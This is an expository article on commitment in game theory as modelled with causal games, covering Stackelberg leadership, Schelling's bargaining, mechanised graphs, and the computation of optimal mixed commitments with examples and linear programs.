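# Commitment in games drawn as causal models

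## What a commitment is and how a causal game is drawn

In game theory, an agent makes a commitment when it fixes its own policy so firmly that it will carry it out even if another choice later looks better. A firm can commit by building a plant before its rival decides how large a plant to build, and a negotiator can commit by accepting instructions that nobody can change until the talks are over. A commitment's binding device is whatever in the world makes it hold, such as a contract, a machine or published code. A precommitment is a commitment that an agent makes before the game begins, and it differs from other commitments only in its timing.

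An agent that decides alone, and whose wishes do not change, gains nothing by binding itself, because it can ignore any option it does not want. (People lock away their savings because they may later want to spend them.) When there are several agents, binding can help, because the others choose based on what they expect the agent to do. If they see it give up some of its options, they change their expectations and may change their choices. The agent can benefit from this even when the policy it has bound itself to would be a poor choice without the binding.

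The idea of commitment is much older than the causal game, a recent tool for describing it exactly. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) built the causal game in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* by combining game theory with the graphs statisticians use for cause and effect.

### Where the idea comes from

The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described a market with a leader in *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* (1934). Two firms sell the same good, and the price falls as their total output grows. The leader sets its output first, and the follower sees it before setting its own. Suppose the price is 5,000 minus total output and each unit costs 1,000 to make. If the firms chose at the same time, each would produce about 1,333 units and earn about 1.78 million. When one firm leads, it produces 2,000 units and earns 2 million, while the follower's best response is to produce 1,000 units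 and earn 1 million.

Once the follower has chosen to make 1,000 units, the leader would do better to cut its own output to 1,500, which would earn it 2.25 million. But its extra profit depends on being unable to make this cut. If it could, the follower would foresee the cut and produce more, and the leader would lose its advantage.

The terms "leader" and "follower" are now also used outside the study of markets. A leader is any agent that commits, and a follower is any agent that chooses afterwards, knowing the commitment. The Stackelberg solution is the leader's best commitment together with the follower's best response to it. By convention, a follower with several best responses picks the one that is best for the leader.

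The American economist Thomas Schelling came to the same structure from bargaining. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a one-page recollection from 1993, he traced the idea to graduate school, where he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory rather than the book itself. He wrote the idea up after years of foreign-aid negotiations. *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) states the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The essay became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he coined the term "strategic move" for a step of this kind.

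His main example is a house that the seller knows is worth $20,000 to the buyer. The buyer announces that he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any higher price he would gain less than $4,000 from the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather walk away. His announcement is now true, and the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

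The buyer's commitment has to be irrevocable, and the seller has to know about it. Schelling saw that contracts are weaker here than they look, because the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. The bet then only changes whom the seller negotiates with. If the seller doesn't know about the commitment, the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. Collins makes both points in *Strategic moves and commitment* with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver can commit herself by removing her steering wheel. But this achieves no more than lying about it would if the other driver can't see that the wheel is gone, and the game is unchanged if she can put it back.

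Schelling's real-life examples are less clear-cut than the house example. Union officials stir up their members before wage talks so that the officials could not accept less than $2 an hour even if they wished to. A government negotiates while bound by a law, and its legislature will not meet in time to change it. Schelling granted that the parties themselves often do not know how strong such a commitment is, and that an observer can seldom tell whether anyone intended the tactic. The examples make the logic plausible but do not show how often it works.

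### Forecasts, warnings and promises

Forecasts, warnings and bare promises resemble commitments but lack their force. A forecast is a belief about what an agent will do. If it is right, it is right because of incentives the agent already had, and stating it doesn't change them. In a warning, the speaker tells the other side about incentives that already exist, as when a shopkeeper tells a supplier that he will buy elsewhere if the price rises, which he would do anyway. A bare promise has nothing to hold the speaker to it once keeping it is against the speaker's interest.

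The words "promise" and "threat" also have a narrower sense, based on content. Slantchev (2014) defines a threat as a pledge to impose costs on an opponent who acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to provide benefits to an opponent who acts in line with them. Collins accordingly reserves the word "commitment" for unconditional moves and classes threats and promises separately. This division is useful, but whether a pledge has conditions is a separate question from whether it binds. A machine that retaliates automatically binds its owner to a threat as tightly as the missing steering wheel binds the driver to her course. Such a threat can be called a conditional commitment, meaning a commitment whose content depends on what another agent does or commits to. Most threats are not enforced by a machine, so their credibility is a further problem.

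### Games, policies and equilibrium

A game consists of agents, the decisions each faces, what each can observe when it decides, any chance events, and the payoff each agent receives for each possible outcome. A decision rule gives the probability that an agent takes each action at one decision, given what it observes there. An agent's policy is the set of all its decision rules. If an agent has only one decision, its policy and its decision rule are the same.

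A policy is a best response if it gives the agent its highest expected payoff against the others' policies. With two agents, π₁ is a best response to π₂ if E[U₁ | π₁, π₂] ≥ E[U₁ | π, π₂] for every policy π available to agent 1. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which each policy is a best response to the others.

*Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) recounts how the concept of equilibrium arose. In 1928, von Neumann defined games as sequences of moves, then reduced them to a single stage at which all players choose complete strategies simultaneously. In 1951, Nash proposed equilibrium as the general solution for games. Myerson calls an equilibrium a complete prediction, one that no agent has reason to upset by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs.

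Commitment enters through the condition that the other players keep their strategies. The Stackelberg leader's output of 2,000 units is not a best response to the follower's 1,000, so the pair is not an equilibrium of the game in which the firms choose simultaneously. The pair arises because the leader's output is already fixed, and the follower knows it, when the follower chooses.

### From Bayesian networks to causal games

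Causal games come at the end of a line of graphical models, each of which adds something to the one before.

A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows, with no path that leads from a variable back to itself. Each variable has a probability distribution that depends only on its parents, the variables with arrows into it, and the product of these distributions is the joint distribution of all the variables. For example, air pressure P might have arrows to a barometer reading B and a storm S. Then Pr(p, b, s) = Pr(p) · Pr(b | p) · Pr(s | p). A storm is more likely given a low reading, and we can use the network to compute how much more likely.

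So far the arrows have no causal meaning, since a network with the arrow from P to B reversed would fit the same probabilities. In a causal Bayesian network, the arrows stand for causal influence, which lets us define Judea Pearl's do-operator. The expression do(B = low) describes someone pushing the barometer's needle down. We compute the result by deleting every arrow into B, setting B to "low", and leaving all other distributions as they were. The probability of a storm stays the same, whereas observing a low reading would have raised it. A softer form of the operator replaces a variable's distribution with another distribution instead of a single value.

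Multi-agent influence diagrams, which Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced in 2003, add agents who make choices to these networks. The diagrams have chance variables, decision variables, and utility variables, which hold the agents' payoffs. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent observes that variable when it decides, and it observes no others. Decision variables come without distributions, and the agents supply them by choosing decision rules. Once every agent has done so, the diagram is an ordinary Bayesian network, which determines each agent's expected payoff.

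Koller and Milch's multi-agent influence diagrams allow non-causal arrows between variables that are not decisions. Hammond and colleagues require these arrows to be causal. They define a causal game as a multi-agent influence diagram that becomes a causal Bayesian network whatever decision rules the agents choose, so the do-operator can be applied anywhere in the game.

### The smallest game, with its mechanisms

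The smallest causal game of interest has two decisions, D₁ and D₂, and two utilities, U₁ and U₂. Each decision has an arrow to each utility because each agent's action affects both payoffs. No arrow joins the decisions, so neither agent sees the other's action before acting. Every game that fits in a two-by-two payoff table has this graph.

This graph does not yet show commitment. To show it, we have to add a place for the leader's decision rule, because a follower that knows of a commitment knows this rule, which can differ from knowing the leader's action. For example, if the leader has committed to tossing a coin, the follower knows the odds but not how the coin landed. Adding an arrow from D₁ to D₂ is not enough, since it only lets agent 2 observe what agent 1 has done.

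Hammond and colleagues make a mechanised graph by giving each variable an extra parent, a node that holds the distribution the variable is drawn from. For a decision D, the added node is its decision rule, Π. For a chance or utility variable, it is a parameter node, Θ, which for a utility amounts to the payoff table. The added nodes are called mechanism variables, and the original ones are called object-level variables. Arrows also run into each decision rule from the mechanisms that matter to the agent's choice of rule. The mechanised graph for the smallest game is shown below.

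| Node | What it holds | Arrows into it from |
|---|---|---|
| D₁ | agent 1's action | Π₁ |
| D₂ | agent 2's action | Π₂ |
| U₁ | agent 1's payoff | D₁, D₂, Θ₁ |
| U₂ | agent 2's payoff | D₁, D₂, Θ₂ |
| Π₁ | agent 1's decision rule | Θ₁, Π₂ |
| Π₂ | agent 2's decision rule | Θ₂, Π₁ |
| Θ₁ | agent 1's payoff table | none |
| Θ₂ | agent 2's payoff table | none |

The arrow from Π₂ to Π₁ is there because agent 1's best decision rule can depend on how agent 2 will act. No arrow runs from Θ₂ to Π₁ because agent 1 would use agent 2's payoffs only to work out what agent 2 will do, and agent 2's decision rule already specifies that.

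Hammond and colleagues prove a general test that gives the same result from the graph alone. The test starts with each mechanism attached only to its own variable. A mechanism matters to the best-response rule for a decision if information can flow from it to what the agent observes when deciding, or, given the decision and those observations, to one of the agent's payoffs downstream of the decision. Information flows along a chain of arrows but stops where two arrows on the path meet head to head, unless the value of that meeting point, or of something downstream of it, is given. An open chain runs from Π₂ through D₂ to U₁, so the graph needs an arrow from Π₂ to Π₁. Every path from Θ₂ to U₁ passes through U₂, where the arrows from Θ₂ and from a decision meet head to head, so information from Θ₂ does not reach U₁.

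With arrows in both directions, Π₁ and Π₂ form a cycle, which a Bayesian network forbids. Object-level variables take their values from their parents, so if an action could be its own ancestor, there would be no order in which to work out the values and no product of distributions to compute. The cycle between Π₁ and Π₂ represents two conditions that must hold together, that each agent's rule is a best response to the other's. A solution is any pair of rules that meets both conditions. In this game the solutions are exactly the Nash equilibria, and there may be several. Because arrows run from mechanisms to object-level variables and never back, the object level is an ordinary acyclic network once a solution is chosen.

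An agent's rationality relation is the assumption about which rules it may choose, given the mechanisms it responds to. It is a relation rather than a function because an agent may be indifferent between several rules, in which case all of them are allowed. The usual choice is best response, but one could instead assume, for example, that an agent is content to come within some margin of its best payoff, or that it acts at random. The framework also assumes that all agents know the parameters of the game. Hammond and colleagues note that one could relax this assumption, but they leave aside the complications that would follow.

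The arrows between mechanisms depart from ordinary causal modelling, which usually assumes that mechanisms are independent. For example, altering a barometer does not change the laws that govern the weather. This assumption is false among agents, because a change to one agent's rule can give another agent a reason to change its own.

### Before or after the policies

The effect of changing a game therefore depends on whether the agents can respond to the change. A pre-policy intervention is made before the agents choose their policies, so they can adapt to it. We compute its effect by altering the game and then solving it. A post-policy intervention is made after the agents have chosen, so they do not adapt, and we compute its effect by solving the game and then altering it. In the mechanised graph, pre-policy interventions act on mechanism variables and post-policy interventions act on object-level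 variables.

Despite their names, pre-policy and post-policy changes differ in who knows about them, not in when they are made, as Hammond and colleagues point out. A rule that an agent signed a year ago is still a post-policy change for everyone who doesn't know about it.

They work the difference out on a version of Michael Spence's job-market game of 1973. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability, and decides whether to go to university. A firm sees the worker's education but not the temperament, and decides whether to hire. A job is worth 5 to the worker; university costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy one 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. There are three sorts of equilibrium:

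- Nobody studies, and the firm hires applicants without a degree. The worker's expected payoff is 5.
- Everybody studies, and the firm hires graduates but too few others to make skipping university worthwhile. The worker expects 3.5.
- Half of the hard workers study and no lazy ones do. The firm hires every graduate and four in five of the rest, and the worker expects 4.

Suppose a lottery now sends the worker to university with probability one half, whatever the worker's temperament. If the firm knows this when it chooses its hiring rule, a degree no longer carries any information, so the firm does best to hire everyone, and the worker's expected payoff is 5 − ½ × 1.5 = 4.25. If the firm does not know, it keeps its earlier rule. In the equilibrium where half of the hard workers study, that rule is to reject one in five applicants without a degree, and the worker's expected payoff under the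 same lottery is only 3.75.

The example also shows exactly how a forecast differs from a commitment. Hammond and colleagues treat a prediction as a selection among equilibria, keeping only those that agree with what one has learned. Someone who learns that the worker always goes to university keeps only the second sort of equilibrium and predicts 3.5. Someone who learns that the worker follows the lottery has no equilibrium left, because none contains that rule. Fixing the rule from outside still works, because the intervention overrides the worker's rationality relation and requires only the firm to respond. A commitment can therefore put in place a rule that the agent would not have followed in any equilibrium of the original game, as Stackelberg's leader does with its 2,000 units.

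### A commitment as an intervention

In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) use this machinery to model a commitment as an intervention on a decision rule. If agent 1, the leader, commits to the rule π₁ in the smallest game, they draw the commitment as do(Π₁ = π₁), which deletes the two arrows into Π₁. Deleting the arrow from Θ₁ means that the leader's own payoffs no longer affect what it does. This represents carrying out a policy even if another choice later looks better. Deleting the arrow from Π₂ breaks the cycle. The arrow from Π₁ to Π₂ remains, and agent 2, the follower, faces an ordinary single-agent decision problem. The strategic effect of a commitment therefore depends on who can adapt to it.

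Committing can improve on an equilibrium for agent 1 only through the remaining arrow, by changing what agent 2 does. Suppose agent 1 commits to a new rule while agent 2 keeps its equilibrium rule. Agent 1's equilibrium rule was already a best response to that rule, so the new one can do no better. The arrow does not guarantee a gain, because it means only that agent 2's best rule depends on agent 1's for some payoff tables. The prisoner's dilemma has the same graph, but each of the two prisoners does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, so a prisoner who commits to staying silent is betrayed.

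With more than two agents, some may know of a commitment while others do not. Mishra and colleagues therefore call an intervention visible to a given agent if that agent can adapt its policy to it. Fully pre-policy and fully post-policy interventions are then the two ends of a range.

The do-operator sets a player's decision rule from outside the game, without representing what keeps the rule in place, so a commitment drawn as do(Π₁ = π₁) is unbreakable by definition. The bet made by Schelling's house-buyer changes his payoff table, Θ₁, rather than fixing his decision rule, and the seller can see the change. Refusing to pay more than $16,000 is then an ordinary best response to the new payoffs. Drawn this way, the commitment lasts until the third party releases him from the bet.

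## A leader who gains by committing to a worse action

A leader can gain by committing to an action that it would never choose freely, even in the smallest causal game, where two agents make one decision each and neither sees the other's action. Mishra and colleagues work through such a game from a 2010 paper by Joshua Letchford and Vincent Conitzer. The leader chooses a row, T or B, and the follower chooses a column, L or R. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

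| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

T gives the leader 1 more than B whichever column the follower chooses, so T strictly dominates B. If the agents choose simultaneously, the leader therefore plays T. The follower expects this and plays L, which gives it 1 instead of 0. (T, L) is the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives the leader 2 and the follower 1.

The leader gains 2 if the follower plays R instead of L, but only 1 by playing T itself instead of B. R is worthwhile for the follower only if the leader is likely enough to play B, and the follower can't expect that from a leader that is free to play T.

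### What the leader can gain

Suppose the leader commits to B and the follower knows it. The follower gets 0 from L and 2 from R, so it plays R, and the leader gets 3. The leader would then rather switch to T and get 4, but like Stackelberg's leader, it gains from committing only because it cannot switch.

The leader can do better still by committing to a decision rule that randomises (a mixed commitment) instead of to a single action (a pure commitment). If it commits to playing T and B with equal probability, the follower expects ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 from L and ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1 from R. The follower still plays R, so the leader expects ½ × 4 + ½ × 3 = 3.5.

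More generally, suppose the leader commits to playing T with probability p. The follower expects p from L and 2(1 − p) from R, so R is a best response when 2(1 − p) ≥ p, or p ≤ 2/3. While the follower plays R, the leader expects 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p. Above 2/3 the follower plays L, and the leader expects 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. The leader's payoff rises from 3 at p = 0 to 3.67 at p = 2/3, falls by 2 just above 2/3, and rises again to 2 at p = 1. The best commitment is to play T with probability 2/3.

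| Leader's rule | Follower's best response | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| T for certain (the equilibrium) | L | 2 | 1 |
| B for certain | R | 3 | 2 |
| T with probability 1/2 | R | 3.5 | 1 |
| T with probability 2/3 | R, tied with L | 3.67 | 0.67 |

At exactly 2/3 the follower is indifferent, and the figure of 3.67 relies on the convention that an indifferent follower picks the column the leader prefers. If the follower picked L, the leader would get 1.67, which is less than it gets without any commitment. The leader can avoid this risk by committing to p = 0.66. The follower then expects 0.68 from R and 0.66 from L, so it picks R and the leader gets 3.66. The follower strictly prefers R for any p below 2/3, but the leader can always do slightly better by moving p closer to 2/3, so without the convention it would have no best commitment.

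A mistake about the follower's payoffs hurts the leader more than an unlucky tie. Conitzer's lecture slides *Extensive-form games* use the same game, except that the follower gets 1 instead of 2 at (B, R). The follower is then indifferent at p = 1/2, and the leader's best commitment gives it 3.5. A leader that thought it was in the original game would commit to p = 2/3, the follower would prefer L by 0.67 to 0.33, and the leader would get 1.67. This error doesn't affect the simpler commitment to B, because the follower then prefers R as long as its payoff at (B, R) is above 0.

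The pure commitment to B raises the follower's payoff from 1 to 2, so both agents do better than in equilibrium, as Mishra and colleagues point out. But a leader that cares only about its own payoff has reason to raise p above 0, and the follower then loses two units for every one that the leader gains. At p = 1/2 the follower is back to its equilibrium payoff of 1, and at p = 2/3 it gets 0.67, less than if the leader had been unable to commit. A follower that responds well never gets less than 0.67, because a lower p raises its payoff from R and a higher p raises its payoff from L.

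### Fixing the rule and forcing the action

Each of these commitments is an intervention do(Π₁ = π₁), which removes the arrows into the leader's decision rule from Θ₁ and Π₂. The arrow from the payoff table Θ₁ ruled out B, because T gives the leader a higher payoff in both columns. The arrows out of Π₁ stay, so the leader still acts on its rule and the follower can respond to B with R.

Forcing the action itself is a different intervention, do(D₁ = B). It cuts the arrow from Π₁ to D₁, so the leader's decision rule no longer determines its action. Mishra and colleagues show that cutting arrows between object-level variables and their parents can also remove arrows among the mechanisms. Here the leader's rule could affect the follower's payoff only through D₁, so cutting that path also removes the arrow from Π₁ to Π₂. A follower that knows of the forced action still plays R, because it responds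 to the action directly. When the leader is certain to play B, the two interventions therefore lead to the same payoffs if the follower sees them. If the follower doesn't see them, it keeps playing L in both cases.

The difference matters once the leader randomises, because setting D₁ to a single value can't represent a mixture of actions. Replacing D₁'s distribution with a coin toss does represent one, and in a game this small it gives the same payoffs as a visible commitment to the same odds, but it again bypasses the leader's rule. The leader loses the benefit of randomising if it tosses the coin first and then commits visibly to the result. Letchford (2013), in *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games*, stresses that committing to a mixture is not the same as randomising over which action to commit to. If the leader drew T with probability 2/3 and showed the follower the draw, the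 follower would answer T with L and B with R, and the leader would expect 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 3 = 2.33, which is less than the 3 it would get by simply committing to B.

The leader's gain from 3 to 3.67 therefore depends on the follower knowing the probabilities but not which action was drawn. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) describes how this can happen when the follower has watched the leader's behaviour over a long run but cannot see the leader's action in its own case. If the follower sees the action before choosing, there is in effect an arrow from D₁ to D₂, and the leader gains nothing by randomising.

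### Finding the best commitment

Conitzer's slides also draw commitment as a game tree, in which the leader moves first and the follower moves after seeing the commitment. The tree has two branches at the root if commitments are pure, but mixed commitments add a branch for every value of p between 0 and 1, so nobody can search it branch by branch. The mechanised graph avoids the infinite tree because a mixed commitment is another value of Π₁, but it doesn't show which value the leader should choose.

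Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a general method for two-player games in 2006. It rests on the fact that a follower facing a fixed rule has a single-agent decision problem and never needs to randomise. The leader can therefore take the follower's actions one at a time and ask, for each, what is the best mixture that makes this action a best response. Each of these problems is a linear program, meaning that both the quantity to maximise and the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, write the program for a follower action a as follows, with pₛ for the probability of the leader's action s:

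- maximise Σₛ pₛ · u₁(s, a)
- subject to Σₛ pₛ · u₂(s, a′) ≤ Σₛ pₛ · u₂(s, a) for every other follower action a′
- with every pₛ ≥ 0 and Σₛ pₛ = 1.

The middle line requires that the follower not prefer any other action to a. In the two-by-two game there are two programs, each with one unknown:

- For L, maximise 1 + p subject to p ≥ 2(1 − p), which requires p ≥ 2/3. The solution is p = 1, with a value of 2.
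- For R, maximise 3 + p subject to 2(1 − p) ≥ p, which requires p ≤ 2/3. The solution is p = 2/3, with a value of 3.67.

The leader takes the solution with the higher value. A program may have no solution, for instance when the follower's action is strictly dominated, but at least one program always has one. A weighted sum over a range of p reaches its maximum at one end of the range, which is why the leader's optimum can fall exactly at the tie at 2/3. The range for R has the follower's indifference at one end and the leader playing B with certainty at the other.

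The method solves one linear program per follower action, and computers solve linear programs in polynomial time (the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size), so it works for large payoff tables. No polynomial-time method is known for finding a Nash equilibrium of the same table. Letchford notes as a further advantage that the leader's best commitment has a definite value, whereas a game can have many equilibria with no basis for choosing among them.

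### When committing can hurt

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The leader wins 1 from the follower if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal odds, and each has an expected payoff of 0. If the leader commits to either side, the follower shows the other and the leader loses 1. The graph is the same as in the game above, and the follower again sees the commitment, but here that information helps only the follower. Letchford cites matching pennies as a game in which a leader that cannot commit to a mixture may do best not to commit.

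If the leader can commit to mixtures, it can commit to the even odds it would have used anyway and still expect 0. In any two-player game, the leader can likewise commit to its part of the equilibrium it likes best. The follower's part remains a best response, and by convention the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, so the leader does at least as well as in that equilibrium. von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove the stronger result that the leader's payoffs, as a set, are at least as high as its payoffs in the Nash and correlated equilibria of the game without commitment. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of actions at random and tells each player only its own part, and each player finds it best to comply.

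Conitzer and Korzhyk give a short proof that the best commitment is worth at least as much to the leader as any correlated equilibrium. They combine the separate linear programs into one, with an unknown for the probability of each pair of actions. Its constraints ensure that the follower is willing to play its part of whichever pair comes up. Adding the same constraints for the leader turns the program into a search for the correlated equilibrium that is best for the leader, and extra constraints can never raise a maximum. In the mechanised graph, dropping the leader's constraints corresponds to deleting the arrows into Π₁.

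The guarantee holds for a game with two players and finitely many actions, in which the leader can commit to any mixture and the follower sees the commitment and plays a best response. It covers only the leader's best commitment, so it is consistent with the 1.67 that a miscalculating leader gets. The phrase "as a set" accounts for ties. In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), von Stengel and Zamir show that the leader's payoff is a single number in a generic game, meaning one without coincidental ties in its payoffs, and can otherwise be anything in an interval. If the follower earns the same whatever happens, for example, no commitment can steer it, and the leader may get less than in its favourite equilibrium because of how the follower chooses between equally good actions.

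*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) proves that, without degenerate ties, a pure commitment can be the best of all commitments, pure or mixed, only if it forms a Nash equilibrium with the follower's response. The two-by-two game shows why. B and R are not an equilibrium, because the leader would rather answer R with T. The follower strictly prefers R to L when the leader plays B, so the leader can shift a little probability from B to T and the follower will still play R. Each such shift raises the leader's payoff.

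### Where the computation becomes hard

The linear-program method assumes that the leader knows the follower's payoffs. If the follower has private information about them, the leader must choose one mixture for several possible types of follower, each of which may respond differently. With two actions and 20 types, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of responses, each needing its own linear program. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2006 that finding the best mixed commitment is then NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found one. Approximation helps little. When the leader knows the odds of each type, Letchford's fast method guarantees only the optimal payoff divided by the number of types, and he proves that no fast method can guarantee more unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

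Sequential games raise a separate difficulty. Letchford finds the best mixed commitment quickly when the game is a tree with two players, no chance events, and no hidden moves. Adding either chance events or hidden moves makes the problem NP-hard, even if the other conditions hold.

His proof for chance events uses a game in which the leader first commits to being kind or harsh for each of several items. The follower then decides whether to take part, and if it does, chance picks one of the items. If the leader is harsh over that item, the leader gains the item's value and the follower loses an amount equal to the item's weight. The follower stays out if its expected loss from taking part is greater than its loss from staying out. To commit well, the leader therefore has to find the most valuable set of items within a limit on total weight. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

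Some of these hard cases can still be approximated efficiently. In *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games*, Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues (2015) give polynomial-time methods that come within any chosen margin of the best commitment in trees with chance events. They also prove that finding the best commitment is NP-hard in sequential games where players sometimes move simultaneously, even without chance events, and leave open whether it can be approximated in these games. Both kinds of game become easy to solve if the leader can also send the follower signals that depend on the leader's randomised plan.

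Signals matter even more when there are several followers, who play a game among themselves after the commitment. Conitzer and Korzhyk illustrate this with the manager of a wildlife refuge who wants a lion to come out to one of two open places. The lion avoids people and can hide, and a photographer will go out only if she is likely to find it. The manager's best plan is to choose which place to visit by tossing a coin, send the lion to the other, and tell the photographer to stay at home. The lion must learn the result of the toss without the photographer learning it, so no mixture over the manager's own actions can replace the messages. Computing such a plan takes time polynomial in the size of the payoff table, for any number of followers. Without messages, even finding the followers' equilibrium that is best for the leader is NP-hard.

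These difficulties remain when the game is drawn as a causal graph. Mishra and colleagues say their algorithm for computing the effects of interventions is intractable in general and practical only for restricted graphs with few agents and actions.

### Adding promised payments

A leader can also commit to paying the follower. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study leaders that commit to both a decision rule and a payment for each outcome of the game. Payments can't be negative, so the leader can't fine the follower. In the mechanised graph, the payments change both payoff tables, Θ₁ and Θ₂, because each payment is added to the follower's payoff and subtracted from the leader's. The promise to pay must be as binding as the decision rule, because payments come due only after the follower has done what the leader wanted.

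When the leader commits to a pure action, the payment needed to bring about a given response is the follower's best payoff against that action minus its payoff from that response. In the two-by-two game, a leader that commits to T can obtain R by promising to pay 1 − 0 = 1 if the outcome is (T, R). The leader then gets 4 − 1 = 3 and the follower gets 1. The leader also gets 3 by committing to B and paying nothing, which the follower prefers because it gets 2.

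For mixed commitments, Sauerberg and Oesterheld add one unknown to each linear program, the follower's expected payment m. In the program for R, the leader maximises 3 + p − m, subject to 2(1 − p) + m ≥ p and m ≥ 0. Up to p = 2/3, the leader doesn't need to pay. Above that, it must pay at least 3p − 2, which leaves it with at most 3 + p − (3p − 2) = 5 − 2p. This falls from 3.67 at p = 2/3 to 3 at p = 1, because each additional unit of probability on T earns the leader 1 and costs it 3 in payments. The program for L still gives at most 2, because the leader would only need to pay for L at values of p where it gets less than 2 even before paying. The best commitment is still T with probability 2/3, with no payment.

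A small payment could also break the tie at 2/3, but the leader loses less by adjusting the odds. To make R better than L by 0.03, the leader can either pay an expected 0.03 or lower p by 0.01, which reduces its expected payoff by only 0.01.

In other games, payments are necessary. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example in which the leader chooses between Top and Bottom and the follower has three actions, listed here one per row. Each cell again gives the leader's payoff first.

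| Follower's action | If the leader plays Top | If the leader plays Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Left | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Middle | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
| Right | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Bottom dominates Top, so the equilibrium is (Bottom, Middle) and the leader gets 0. The leader wants the follower to play Left. Playing Top with some probability makes Middle less attractive, but Right gives the follower at least as much as Left, and more whenever the leader might play Bottom. Payments alone don't help because, if the leader is certain to play Bottom, it would have to pay 2 to draw the follower away from Middle, which uses up everything the leader gains.

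The leader can combine a mixed strategy with a payment by committing to Top with probability 1/3 and promising the follower 1 if the outcome is (Bottom, Left). The mixture keeps the follower from preferring Middle, and the payment keeps it from preferring Right. All three actions then give the follower an expected payoff of 2/3, so it picks Left by the usual convention. The leader's expected payoff is 1/3 × (−1) + 2/3 × (2 − 1) = 1/3.

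### Randomised patrols

The best-known use of these methods is in security. Los Angeles International Airport began using a system called ARMOR in 2007 to schedule vehicle checkpoints and canine patrols. Letchford also lists a system that has assigned US air marshals to international flights since 2009 and one that has scheduled Coast Guard patrols in the port of Boston since 2011. Conitzer and Korzhyk suggest that such deployments did the most to encourage research on computing commitments.

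The defender is the leader and has too few patrols to cover every target. It commits to a probability for each patrol schedule and draws one schedule each day. A potential attacker is the follower. It studies the patrols, then picks the target with the highest expected payoff, given how likely each one is to be guarded. As in the two-by-two game, the defender benefits from randomising only if the attacker doesn't know the day's draw.

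The model also assumes that the attacker knows the odds. Bošanský and colleagues describe an attacker that monitors how often the defender uses each schedule, but this describes the model, not what real attackers have done. Letchford writes that the effectiveness of such surveillance is uncertain. He describes laboratory tests in which people played a pirate-and-treasure game based on the airport's problem. These tests provide evidence about how people respond to a patrol policy, but not about whether real attackers learn it. Several agencies adopted the systems, which is evidence that the schedules were workable but little evidence about whether attackers were watching them.

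In some security games, the defender can randomize with the same odds whether or not the attacker has studied them. Letchford reports a 2011 result by Dmytro Korzhyk and colleagues that, under a natural restriction on these games, any optimal commitment is also part of a Nash equilibrium. In the two-by-two game, by contrast, the leader's mixture belongs to no equilibrium. The result depends on the attacker hitting a single target. When Korzhyk and colleagues allowed attacks on several targets at once, the best commitment could differ from the equilibrium strategy and became NP-hard to compute.

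## A commitment that is hidden or seen through noise

In the two-by-two game, a leader that visibly commits to B gets 3 instead of its equilibrium payoff of 2, because the follower answers B with R. The follower can do this only if it knows of the commitment. A follower that is unaware of the commitment misunderstands the game. Even one that understands the game perfectly can have good reason to disbelieve a report of the leader's move if such reports are sometimes wrong.

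### Letting each agent see different changes

The main technical advance of Mishra and colleagues is a way to work out what happens when each agent knows of a different subset of the changes made to a game. They start from four primitive interventions:

- Replace the distribution of an object-level variable, and its parents if necessary. Forcing the leader's action with do(D₁ = B) is an example.
- Replace what a mechanism variable holds. A commitment do(Π₁ = π₁) does this, and so does a new payoff table.
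- Add an object-level variable, with its arrows.
- Remove an object-level variable, with its arrows.

They prove that these four are enough to build any intervention on a causal game. The proof is to add every variable of the new game, remove every variable of the old one, and attach the new rationality relations, though fewer steps are usually enough. Replacing a variable's distribution is convenient but strictly redundant, since one could remove the variable and add a new one.

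Each agent then has its own set of visible interventions. In the job-market game, the worker may have another job offer unknown to the firm, while the firm has new hiring quotas unknown to the worker. Neither agent knows everything the other knows, so the agents can't be ordered so that each sees all the interventions the previous one sees, plus some more.

Mishra and colleagues get around this by undoing changes. Their decomposition theorem states that, whatever each agent can see, there is an ordered list of stages, each a set of primitive interventions, such that every agent sees the game as it stands after one of the stages. In the job-market example, the first stage adds the outside offer, and the worker chooses a policy. The next stage removes the offer and adds the quotas, and the firm chooses its policy. A last stage can restore the offer so that both policies play out in the real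 game. The order matters because a later change can overwrite an earlier one. For example, fixing an action at T and then at B leaves it at B.

The algorithm works through the stages. At each one, it applies the changes, solves the resulting game, and fixes the decision rules of the agents whose view this is. If the game has several solutions, it picks one at random. Once an agent's rule is fixed, the agent can't respond to later changes, although a later intervention can still overwrite the rule. (The published pseudocode applies each stage's changes after the agents have chosen, but the theorem and the worked examples require the changes to come first.)

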